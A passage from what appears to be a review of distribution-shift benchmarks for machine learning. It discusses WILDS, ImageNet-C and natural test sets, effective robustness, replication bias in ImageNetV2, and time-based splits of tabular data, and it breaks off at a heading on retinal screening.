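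Comparing an average with a worst case has a different weakness, because chance alone can produce a gap. For the Amazon reviews, the OOD score is the 10th percentile of per-user accuracy, which was 53.8%, against an average of 71.9%. Suppose the model were equally good for every user and each had 50 test reviews (an invented number). Per-user accuracy would then have a standard error of √(0.719 × 0.281/50), or 6.4 points, and the 10th percentile would be about 1.28 standard errors below the average, at 63.8%. In this example, chance would account for 8 points of the 18-point gap.

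### The results in 2021

The table shows how standard models performed on all ten datasets, along with the best result from CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, three of the specialised training methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had also tested in DomainBed. Scores are percentages, except for the wealth estimates, which are scored by correlation.

| Task and metric | What changes | Comparison | ERM, ID | ERM, OOD | Best specialised method, OOD |
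|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming animals (macro F1) | Camera | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Finding tumours (accuracy) | Hospital | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Identifying genetic treatments of cells (accuracy) | Batch of experiments | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 |
| Predicting the effects of molecules (average precision) | Molecular structure | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 |
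| Finding wheat heads (accuracy) | Country | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 47.9* |
| Flagging toxic comments (worst-group accuracy) | Demographic group | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Classifying land use (worst-region accuracy) | Year and region | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Estimating wealth (lower of the urban and rural correlations) | Country | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
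| Predicting review stars (10th-percentile accuracy) | User | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Completing code (accuracy on method and class names) | Code repository | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

*Group DRO only, on a slightly different test set where ERM scored 51.2.

The specialised methods clearly beat ERM only on the toxic comments, where the worst-performing group is a small part of the training data and Group DRO gives it more weight. CORAL and IRM also did well on this dataset, at 65.6% and 66.3%, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to a side effect of their software, which sampled small groups more often when running those methods. On the wildlife photographs, CORAL was 1.8 points ahead of ERM, a small difference given that there were three training runs.

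Elsewhere the extra penalties sometimes kept the models from fitting even their training data well. On the molecules, CORAL and IRM reached an average precision of 20.0% and 15.9% on the training data, compared with 36.1% for ERM. The comparison somewhat favours ERM, because Koh and colleagues generally chose the main settings for ERM and reused them for the other methods, then tried three penalty strengths for CORAL and four for IRM. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found much the same on DomainBed, where they tuned every method separately.

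A realistic split that combines several shifts can also reveal problems that testing each shift separately would miss. In the satellite images, accuracy differed little between regions of the world when the test images came from the same years as the training images, but it differed widely when they came from later years.

### Many images, few hospitals

Camelyon17's test set contains 85,054 patches. If they were independent, the standard error at 70.3% accuracy would be √(0.703 × 0.297/85,054), or 0.16 percentage points. But when Koh and colleagues trained the same model ten times, changing only the random seed, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, about 40 times as large. All ten models learned from the same three hospitals, but some happened to use features that worked at the test hospital and others did not.

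Researchers can average out this noise by training more models, and with ten runs the average has a standard error of about 2 points. But neither more runs nor more patches can show how much accuracy varies between hospitals, because every test patch comes from the same hospital. The only other unseen hospital is the one Koh and colleagues used for validation, where ERM averaged 84.9%.

Accuracy at these two hospitals tells us little about accuracy at others. Their average accuracy is 77.6%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Even if they were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval based on only two hospitals would extend 12.7 standard errors, or 93 points, in each direction, covering every possible accuracy. They are not a random sample, because Koh and colleagues tuned the models on one and chose the other for its unusual appearance.

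The two hospitals also give nearly opposite rankings of the training methods:

| Method | Accuracy at the validation hospital | Accuracy at the test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | 85.5% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| CORAL | 86.2% | 59.5% |

The differences at the validation hospital are small enough to be noise. At the test hospital, ERM leads CORAL by 10.8 points, which is more than three standard errors, so the difference is probably real for that hospital, but whether it would hold at a sixth is unknown. Koh and colleagues ask anyone who submits results on Camelyon17 to do ten runs rather than the usual three, and advise developers not to use the test hospital's data until the final evaluation.

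Most of the other datasets have more test domains than Camelyon17. The wildlife test set covers 48 cameras, and the wheat test set covers 21 photography sessions. These test sets have far fewer images than Camelyon17 (the wheat test set has only 1,434), but their results better predict how a model will perform on a new camera or field.

### The same datasets in 2026

Models trained from scratch still generalize poorly on Camelyon17. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) closely follows the original ERM recipe and reports 96.6% accuracy at the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two unseen ones.

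Earlier training on other pathology images can remove the drop, although it doesn't always. Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, used a model that had already learned from about 40 million such images. They kept it fixed and trained only a small classifier on the features it produced. The accuracy at the test hospital depended heavily on the type of classifier:

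| Model | Accuracy at the test hospital | AUC | Share of tumour patches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained features, the paper's new classifier | 97.3% | 0.992 | 3.1% |
| Pretrained features, an older classifier of the same family | 84.8% | 0.994 | 30.4% |
| Pretrained features, small neural network | 81.1% | 0.956 | 37.7% |
| U-Net, trained from scratch | 81.7% | 0.893 | 21.7% |
| Vision transformer, trained from scratch | 54.8% | 0.651 | 79.8% |

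The first two classifiers have similar AUCs, so they rank patches almost equally well. The second misses ten times as many tumours because its cut-off is badly placed for the new hospital. The hospital could correct the cut-off with a few labelled slides of its own, but a model that ranks patches badly would be harder to fix.

*HypCBC* (2026), which introduces another method for medical images, reports 94.0% at the test hospital for its ERM baseline, with a spread of only 0.2 points over five runs. The same baseline scored 91.2% at the validation hospital, so the test hospital was the easier of the two unseen hospitals. In 2021, ERM had done almost 15 points worse at the test hospital than at the validation hospital. ERM is only a training rule, so two ERM baselines can use very different networks. The difficulty of the test hospital's slides therefore depends on the model.

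Progress has been much slower on CivilComments, the toxic comment dataset. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 59.0% for ERM with BERT and 55.7% with RoBERTa, a related language model. The best result it lists is 72.1%, from a method that retrains only the model's last layer on balanced groups. Group DRO had reached 70.0% in 2021.

Part of the difficulty is the metric. On CivilComments, WILDS scores a model by its worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of 16 accuracies, one for toxic and one for harmless comments in each of eight demographic groups. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, found that this score mostly reflects how often a model answers "toxic". Suppose a model recognises 50% of toxic comments and 95% of harmless ones in the worst group. If it labels comments toxic more often, those figures might change to 70% and 75%. Its score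 would rise by 20 points, although the average of the two accuracies would still be 72.5%.

They also tested how much a minimum over groups exaggerates progress. They gave a language model 36 different prompts for the task and scored each prompt by averaging the two accuracies within each group, then taking the lowest average. The best prompt improved on the original by 1.9 points. But if none of the prompts had been better, noise alone would have given the best of 36 an average gain of 2.7 points. On a second dataset, Marchenko and Somov found 17 significant gains. None remained significant when they divided the same examples into ten random groups and looked at the worst, because each group was a small, noisy sample. A worst-group score is closer to what users of a toxicity filter care about, but it takes much more data to measure.

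### Making realistic data easy to use

Koh and colleagues wrote software to recover some of the convenience of a stress test. Their package downloads a dataset, divides it into fixed training, validation and test sets, and computes the official metrics in a few lines of code. It comes with scripts for default models and settings, so a researcher can test a new training method on satellite images without expertise in satellite imagery. In a 2021 post, the Stanford AI Lab listed about ten studies that had already used WILDS, on subjects from new training methods to measuring a model's uncertainty.

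Running the whole suite is still much more work than running ImageNet-C, which requires no training. According to the WILDS project page, the ten datasets are about 110 gigabytes to download, and training and testing each default model once takes 67 hours in total on a V100, an older graphics processor. Repeating the runs as many times as Koh and colleagues did takes about 234 hours, or almost ten days, for a single method before any tuning. Camelyon17 takes only two hours per run, but the project page advises against developing methods on it alone because its results vary so much between random seeds.

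Fixed splits have been useful as the benchmark has aged. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* reports that the original download site was unreachable, but that a copy found elsewhere had splits of exactly the official sizes. The project has since moved most of its data to a new host. It no longer maintains its leaderboard, so researchers have to collect recent scores from separate papers and check whether the models and rules were the same.

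Those rules bring back some of the artificiality that the data were meant to avoid. To make training methods comparable, the main leaderboard's rules called for the default models and no outside data. For Camelyon17, they also excluded pretrained models and techniques that adjust colours, though a separate track allowed both. Yet Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which altering the stain colours of training images closed the gap on a similar dataset. A pathology company would use all of these aids, so results from the strict track are a poor estimate of how well a careful developer could do, even though they allow a fair comparison of general training methods.

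### TableShift and Wild-Time

Two later suites apply the same approach to other kinds of shift. *TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) covers data in tables, which WILDS lacks, with 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from fields including health care, finance and education. Its main study found that methods designed for robustness could narrow the gap between ID and OOD accuracy, but also lowered ID accuracy. The gap was strongly related to changes in how common each answer was. This relationship could not have appeared in Camelyon17, because Koh and colleagues had balanced its labels.

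*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) contains five datasets in which the test data come from later years than the training data. Performance fell by 20% on average, and none of the 13 methods tested solved the problem. Time is a natural way to split the data because every deployed model has to work on data from after its training. The tasks vary in realism. One is to predict what will happen to hospital patients. Another, which few people need a program for, is to tell whether a school yearbook portrait shows a boy or a girl. The portraits are easy to download, but researchers must get permission to use the patient records.

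## Do results on synthetic shifts predict results on natural ones?

A synthetic test like ImageNet-C can replace a more expensive natural one only if the models and methods that do well on corrupted photographs also do well on uncorrupted photographs from a new source. Around 2020, two research groups tested this with ImageNet classifiers and reached opposite conclusions, although their measurements mostly agree.

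### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues argue that accuracy under shift is a poor measure of robustness because it also depends on the model's accuracy on ordinary images. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the ordinary test set to 75% on a shifted one, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate under the shift, but it loses 14 points while the first loses only 5.

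The size of a classifier's drop in accuracy isn't a fair measure of its robustness. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which introduced the ImageNetV2 test set, reports that each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with more than one extra point on ImageNetV2. More accurate classifiers therefore had smaller drops even if nobody had tried to make them robust.

Taori and colleagues instead compare each model with what its ordinary accuracy would predict. They take standard models, plot accuracy on the ordinary test set against accuracy on the shifted one, and fit a line. If β(x) is the line's prediction for a model with ordinary accuracy x, the effective robustness of a model f is

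ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is its ordinary accuracy and acc₂ its accuracy under the shift. Suppose the line predicts 66% for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy and 79% for a model with 90% (both invented numbers). The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of 75 − 66 = 9 points, and the second has 76 − 79 = −3 points.

The line is straight only after Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the distance from 98% to 99% is about 18 times the distance from 50% to 51%.

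A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless, if it lowers ordinary accuracy so much that the model does worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift when developers apply a method to a model f and get a new model f′:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Adversarial training, which trains a model on images with tiny alterations computed to fool it, shows why both measures are needed. Taori and colleagues tested such models on video, counting a frame as correct only if the model also classified all the similar frames around it correctly. On one of the two video collections, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. On average, they did better than other models with equally low ordinary accuracy, but worse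 than the original ResNet-50.

### A test of 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard models, 86 that used some method meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. The synthetic tests covered 20 kinds of image corruption, pictures redrawn in other artistic styles, and adversarial attacks, which compute tiny pixel changes that make a particular model fail. The natural tests were ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet (photographs of objects in unusual poses and cluttered scenes) and frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.

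Most of the robustness methods worked on the synthetic shifts they were meant for but had little or no effect on the natural ones. For all models except the standard ones, the table shows how strongly robustness to each kind of synthetic shift correlated with effective robustness on natural test sets. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R after the other group had published it.

| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
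|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2, compared with about 37% on the first set of video frames. Taori and colleagues do not settle why the second figure is higher, but one possible reason is that video frames, like many of the corrupted images, are often blurred and compressed. Training ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on YTBB-Robust by 6.3 points.

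The ImageNetV2 figure is low partly because there is so little variation to predict. Even the outliers that Taori and colleagues identify among the more accurate models are only one or two points above the line. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so each model's accuracy has a standard error of about half a point. Some of that error cancels because all the models are tested on the same images, but what remains would weaken any correlation. The variation is small because the robustness methods had so little effect, however, so this explanation doesn't count in their favor.

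Some individual corruptions predicted natural robustness better than the average did. For brightness, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was 0.56 on the published ImageNet-C files, which are also JPEG-compressed. When Taori and colleagues changed the brightness without compressing the images afterward, that correlation fell to 0.34, and the correlation with ObjectNet fell from 0.48 to 0.11.

A correlation also doesn't mean that training on a corruption will help with natural shifts. Taori and colleagues trained one model on pictures with altered colour saturation. When they altered the saturation of the test images, this model lost 1% in accuracy, compared with 12% for an ordinary model. But across neighbouring video frames it lost 18%, compared with 19% for the ordinary model. Training on one corruption usually didn't help with other corruptions either.

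Only training on larger and more diverse data helped on several natural shifts, and its benefits were uneven. A model trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, but one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.2. At best, extra data reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

To see whether the number of images explained this, Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, and on subsets with fewer classes. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy, but the models stayed on the line. Size alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough, at least for training sets smaller than ImageNet. The diversity or labelling of the larger collections may matter more, but this experiment couldn't test that.

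### The reply

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues responded to a 2019 draft of the study. They thought a few natural test sets, each differing from ImageNet in several unspecified ways, could not settle the question. They built four new ones: ImageNet-R, the StreetView shopfronts, a set of clothing photographs called DeepFashion Remixed, and Real Blurry Images.

Real Blurry Images is the most direct check on ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and colleagues built it to compare ImageNet-C's synthetic blurs with real ones. They collected 1,000 photographs by searching Flickr for the names of ImageNet objects with the word "blurry", then used the photographs to test methods known to help on ImageNet-C.

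Two of these methods alter the training images. AugMix combines simple operations at random, such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, runs each picture through a neural network built for compressing or enlarging images, and randomly disturbs that network's weights and signals. This distorts the picture, but it still shows the same object. Neither method uses ImageNet-C's corruptions.

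The table gives error rates in percent, except for ImageNet-C, where the score is the mean corruption error. Lower is better throughout.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 58.7 | 63.9 |
| with pretraining on 10 times as much data | 22.4 | 65.8 | 54.8 | 62.8 |
| with speckle noise in training | 24.2 | 68.3 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
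| with training images redrawn in artistic styles | 25.4 | 69.3 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| with AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| with DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 21.7 | 69.3 | 54.3 | 58.7 |

Every method in the table that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the real blurry photographs. Higher accuracy on ImageNet can't explain this, because the model with both DeepAugment and AugMix was slightly worse than plain ResNet-50 on ImageNet but 7 points better on the blurry photographs. That gain was much smaller than the one on synthetic blur, where the same model's error fell from 65% to 45%. With 1,000 blurry photographs, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so differences of a few tenths of a point between methods on those photographs mean little.

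Training on synthetic alterations can help with natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, combining DeepAugment and AugMix reduced the error rate from 63.9% to 53.2%. The error rate on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 kinds of object stayed at about 8%.

The same column also shows the limits of ImageNet-C as a predictor. Extra pretraining and AugMix improved the ImageNet-C score almost equally, to 65.8 and 65.3. On ImageNet-R, AugMix reduced the error rate by 5 points, while extra pretraining reduced it by only 1.1. Redrawing the training images in artistic styles helped less than both on ImageNet-C but more than both on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and drawings.

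Hendrycks and colleagues found much less transfer on their other two datasets. For DeepFashion Remixed, they trained models to recognise types of clothing, then tested them on images that differed in garment size, how much of the garment was hidden, viewpoint or zoom. ResNet-50's mean average precision, where higher is better, was 77.6 under familiar conditions and averaged 55.1 across the eight shifted test sets. No method narrowed this gap by much. Deleting random rectangles from the training images imitates hidden garments quite directly, but it raised the score on heavily hidden garments only from 41.2 to 42.6. Redrawing the images in artistic styles raised it to 43.2.

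On the shopfronts, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2% in familiar conditions, 28.6% with an older camera and 56.7% in France. AugMix reduced the French error rate to 55.4%, and the other three augmentations, including DeepAugment, raised it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that French buildings and shop designs look different in ways that none of these augmentations imitate. They tested only augmentations because of the 30-day limit on keeping the data, so larger models or more pretraining might have done better in France.

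### Where the two groups agree

Taori and colleagues then ran their own tests on the DeepAugment models. ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix was 10.2 points above the line on ImageNet-R, which confirms the result. DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R rose from 0.35 to 0.76 when they counted only models with robustness methods other than adversarial training.

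Both groups' results fit the explanation that a gain on a synthetic shift carries over when the synthetic change resembles the natural one. Training on images with synthetic blur and similar damage helps with real blur. Training on images with distorted textures helps with embroidery and cartoons, whose textures differ from those in photographs. Neither method helps much with foreign shopfronts or with the new, ordinary photographs in ImageNetV2.

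Each group's general conclusion is therefore somewhat too broad. Hendrycks and colleagues call ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness", but they compared only its blur corruptions with real counterparts. Taori and colleagues write that there is often little or no transfer to natural shifts, but this describes results on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet much better than results on video frames or ImageNet-R. Both groups advise researchers who test on synthetic shifts to test on natural ones as well.

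In a third study, *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) examined how much robustness tests add to plain ImageNet accuracy. They tested 39 models from 12 families on 23 measures of robustness. They then trained a simple classifier to predict a model's family from its ImageNet accuracy, and checked whether adding a robustness score improved the predictions. Most scores added little. Scores from video and other separately collected datasets added the most, while scores from datasets derived from ImageNet, such as ImageNet-C, added very little. Because the study covered only 39 models, this ranking of the tests could change with a different set.

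Djolonga and colleagues also found an improvement that testing on ImageNet-C would miss. Training usually crops pictures at random sizes, so objects often appear larger or smaller in training than in testing. Testing at a better-chosen resolution substantially improved most models' accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and a short extra round of training at that resolution often improved it further. This rarely helped on ImageNet-C, because its pictures are only 224 pixels wide and enlarging them adds no information. The gains on the other test sets are somewhat overstated, since the researchers used the test results to pick the best resolution.

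Djolonga and colleagues seem more optimistic about training data than Taori and colleagues. When they pretrained a large network on 13 million images instead of 1 million, and for ten times as long, its error rate fell by 20–30% on most shifted test sets. But unlike effective robustness, this figure includes any improvement that higher accuracy on unshifted data would predict.

SI-Score is a synthetic test designed to find out why larger models and datasets helped. Its images show 614 objects cut out of photographs and pasted onto 867 plain backgrounds, with only the object's size, position or angle changed. Models with more pretraining had accuracy that varied less with these changes. A synthetic test suits this purpose because collecting real photographs of the same object in 441 positions would be impractical. Researchers can use it to explain what a model has learned even if its scores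 don't predict accuracy on other data.

### From standard images to satellite data

A method can also help on one natural shift and do harm on another. Xie, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *In-N-Out*, studied what happens when developers give a model extra information along with each image. They used three datasets:

- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The model had to predict whether the label was male or female, and the test photographs showed people in hats. The extra information was seven attributes, such as whether the person had a beard.
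- Cropland contains satellite images of the American Midwest, and the model had to recognise farmland. The test images came from two states that were not in the training data. The extra information was the location and additional measurements of vegetation.
- Landcover contains satellite measurements from around the world, with Africa held out for testing. The model had to name the type of land, and the extra information was climate data.

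Using the extra information as an input raised ID accuracy on all three. OOD accuracy rose on CelebA but fell on both satellite datasets:

| Use of the extra information | CelebA, OOD | Cropland, OOD | Landcover, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 90.3% | 58.3% |
| As an input | 77.4% | 84.2% | 54.8% |
| As something to predict during pretraining | 77.7% | 91.6% | 61.0% |

The first approach helps on CelebA but hurts performance on satellite images, so a researcher who tested it only on CelebA would have wrongly recommended it for satellite images. The evidence of harm is stronger for Cropland than for Landcover, where the error margins of the two scores overlap slightly.

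Xie and colleagues explain the harm with a linear model. If a model multiplies an extra input z by a coefficient that is wrong by a small amount e, its prediction is off by e × z. This error does little damage in training if z varies little there, but z can be much larger in a new region, where the same wrong coefficient matters more. On Cropland, the coordinates seem to have been the problem, since a model given only the vegetation measurements improved OOD accuracy by 1.5%.

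All three of these shifts are natural, so results on a test set of unaltered images don't necessarily predict results on other natural shifts. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, a more recent comparison, also found that datasets where the designers controlled the shift overstated how much pretraining helped on real-world datasets. Pretraining raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 60.1% to 82.6% on the controlled datasets, but only from 52.6% to 67.8% on the real-world ones. For the smaller ResNet-18, the gains were 19.1 and 7.7 points, respectively.

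### How a natural test set can mislead

Natural test sets can also have errors that inflate the measured drop in accuracy. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop on ImageNetV2 to how its makers had matched the new photographs to the old ones.

The new photographs in ImageNetV2 were meant to be as easy to recognise as the originals in ImageNet. About ten people judged whether each photograph showed the object in its label. The share who said yes is called the photograph's selection frequency, and models are more accurate when it is high. The new photographs were chosen from Flickr so that their selection frequencies had the same distribution as ImageNet's.

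With only ten people per photograph, a selection frequency is a noisy estimate. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land heads, and coins in the second are fair. If someone flips each coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. Those coins appear to match the first pile, but they will land heads only half the time in later flips.

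Similarly, the Flickr pool had many photographs that were hard to recognise, and some of them got high scores by luck. The ImageNet photographs had already passed a strict selection, so a high score for one of them was more likely to be accurate. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a simple model. If the true selection frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and ImageNet's follow one with parameters α + 1 and β, then matching with n people per photograph produces a mixture:

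n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet's distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr's distribution

With α = β = 2 and ten people, 4/14, or 29%, of the new dataset would follow the Flickr distribution. With 40 people, the share would be 9%, and it would never reach zero however many people the makers asked.

Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 new people about each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although the original measurements had put ImageNetV2 slightly ahead. When the researchers gave more weight to the easier ImageNetV2 photographs so that the measured frequencies matched, the drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Estimates from 40 people are still noisy, so the researchers also modelled the remaining noise, which reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

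The order of the models was more reliable than the size of the drop. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports that the best models on the old test set were still the best on the new one. The correction doesn't overturn the results on effective robustness, which compare models with each other on the same photographs, but it does change how to read them. If about 8 of the 12 points come from photographs that are harder to recognise, a method that protects against distribution shift could recover only the rest. Taori and colleagues would probably disagree, because people did about equally well on both test sets in an earlier experiment, which suggests that a good enough classifier could too.

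ImageNet-R has a different weakness. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated images in which a shift becomes gradually stronger, notes that the pictures in ImageNet-R differ from photographs in shape and perspective as well as style. A low score therefore doesn't show which of these differences the model failed to handle.

### New tests since 2025

The largest recent comparison uses street scenes. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a picture as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of city photographs. The researchers applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to other Cityscapes pictures and compared the models' scores on these with their scores on ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog,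 rain and snow.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

These results support the idea that some synthetic changes are good substitutes for natural ones and others aren't, but they also show that people can't reliably tell which by looking. Synthetic snow looks quite different from real snow but is the best predictor in the table, and synthetic frost predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does. Designers would need to check each corruption against real photographs before relying on it, which reduces the savings.

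Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion from the average, that researchers don't need to photograph shifted conditions, is too strong because their main analysis compares raw scores. A model that is better at street scenes in general will tend to score higher on both tests, even if it's no more robust. The same problem affected an earlier study of video, which found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on neighbouring frames and accuracy under colour changes. Taori and colleagues got correlations between 0.1 and 0.5 after adjusting for ordinary accuracy, although some of the difference may come from how they prepared the video data.

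Raw scores are still useful for choosing which finished model will do best in bad weather, but they are less useful to someone developing a training method, who needs to know whether an improvement on synthetic snow will carry over to real snow. *CNS-Bench* includes a small test of whether such improvements carry over. It retrains a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and the benchmark's generated images. The retrained model did better on a real shifted dataset, with no significant loss on ImageNet.

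The severity of a synthetic shift also affects the result. *CNS-Bench* tested models at seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, and their ranking changed from one level to another. Agnihotri and colleagues used only the middle of the five standard levels, because earlier work had found the lowest too weak for street scenes and the highest too strong.

Researchers now often report synthetic and natural tests side by side. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) studies models that adapt during use and can ask for a limited number of labels. It reports results on ImageNet-C, which is synthetic, and on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and a set of sketches, and describes the two groups as "complementary axes of robustness". Like several earlier papers in its field, it runs ImageNet-C only at the highest severity, so its results there may not hold for milder corruptions.

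## Do results on application data predict performance in actual use?

Results on data from a real application may still predict a model's performance there poorly, for three reasons. The data may be old, or someone may have removed cases that a user would have to deal with. The metric may not measure what users need. For example, it may count a correct warning as a success even if it comes too late to help. People also affect both the model's input and how its output is used, as when a nurse takes the photograph that a model classifies or a doctor decides whether to act on a model's alert.

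Old or cleaned data create a distribution shift between the test set and real use. A poorly chosen metric can mislead even if the data match perfectly, so a drop in performance in real use is not always evidence of a shift.

### From ImageNet to practical tasks

Most image benchmarks, including ImageNet, use pictures from the web. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, asked whether models that do better on ImageNet also do better on images that specialists collected for a practical purpose. They took 19 ImageNet models with accuracies from 57% to 83%, trained each further on six such datasets, and tuned the settings extensively.

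The table covers the models above 70% on ImageNet. The slope is the number of points gained on the practical dataset for each extra point on ImageNet. Every metric is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Metric | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming animals in wildlife photographs | Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | Weighted kappa (agreement with doctors' grades) | 0.06 | 0.01 |
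| Locating proteins in microscope images | Macro F1 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Detecting melanoma, a skin cancer | AUC | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing diseased cassava leaves | Accuracy | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | Accuracy | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Models that scored ten points higher on ImageNet tended to score about a tenth of a point higher on the eye photographs. The narrow range of models weakens the correlations but wouldn't by itself flatten the slopes.

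A flat slope could also mean that the models had reached the best possible score. This is probably true of the satellite images, where every model above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. The models could still have improved on the eye photographs, where altering the colours and geometry of the training images raised the kappa by about 0.03. With this and other additions, ResNet-50 reached 0.896 in the public competition that supplied the data, while the larger ResNet-152 reached 0.890. The winning entry scored 0.936.

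The results also depended on the choice of metric. When Fang and colleagues scored the melanoma models by plain accuracy instead of AUC, the scores followed ImageNet performance more closely.

However, Fang and colleagues did not run field tests. They split most of the datasets at random and tested the wildlife models only on cameras that had also supplied training images. Their results show that progress on web images may not help with practical images, but the tests left out the shifts that would occur after training.

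### Splitting by time

A random split hides shifts that happen over time. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 datasets that researchers use to compare methods for data in tables. Eleven had leaks, such as near-duplicate rows in the training and test sets. Another 13 were synthetic or of unknown origin, and 25 were not really tables (some were flattened images). Among the datasets without such problems, 53 could have drifted over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by date.

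Rubachev and colleagues therefore assembled eight industrial datasets with timestamps, four from public competitions and four from systems in use at a large technology company. The tasks include predicting loan defaults, restaurant cooking times and grocery deliveries. The datasets have a median of 261 columns, compared with 10 to 23 in the older collections.

To isolate the effect of the split, the paper divided each dataset three times by date and three times at random, keeping the sizes the same. It then compared four methods, running each with 15 random seeds. On six of the eight datasets, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had a smaller lead over the neural networks with date splits than with random ones. TabR, which looks up similar training rows before making a prediction, beat a plain neural network on the cooking and insurance data under random splits, but was slightly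 behind it on both in the paper's main results, which use a split by date.

If a snowstorm delays every delivery on one evening, a random split puts some of those deliveries in the training set and others in the test set. A model can then learn about the delay from the same evening it has to predict. In actual use, it could learn only from earlier evenings. Rubachev and colleagues suspect that XGBoost benefits from this kind of leak, but they did not test this directly.

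They also found that TabR and some longer training procedures, which had helped on older benchmarks, did not help on theirs. Time may not be the only reason, because the new datasets also have many more columns.

Some of the differences between methods are small. On the house-price data, XGBoost had an error of 0.2419 and the best single neural network 0.2438. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0043 for that type of network on the same dataset, so the order could easily reverse in a comparison based on one training run.

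### Retinal screening in Thailand

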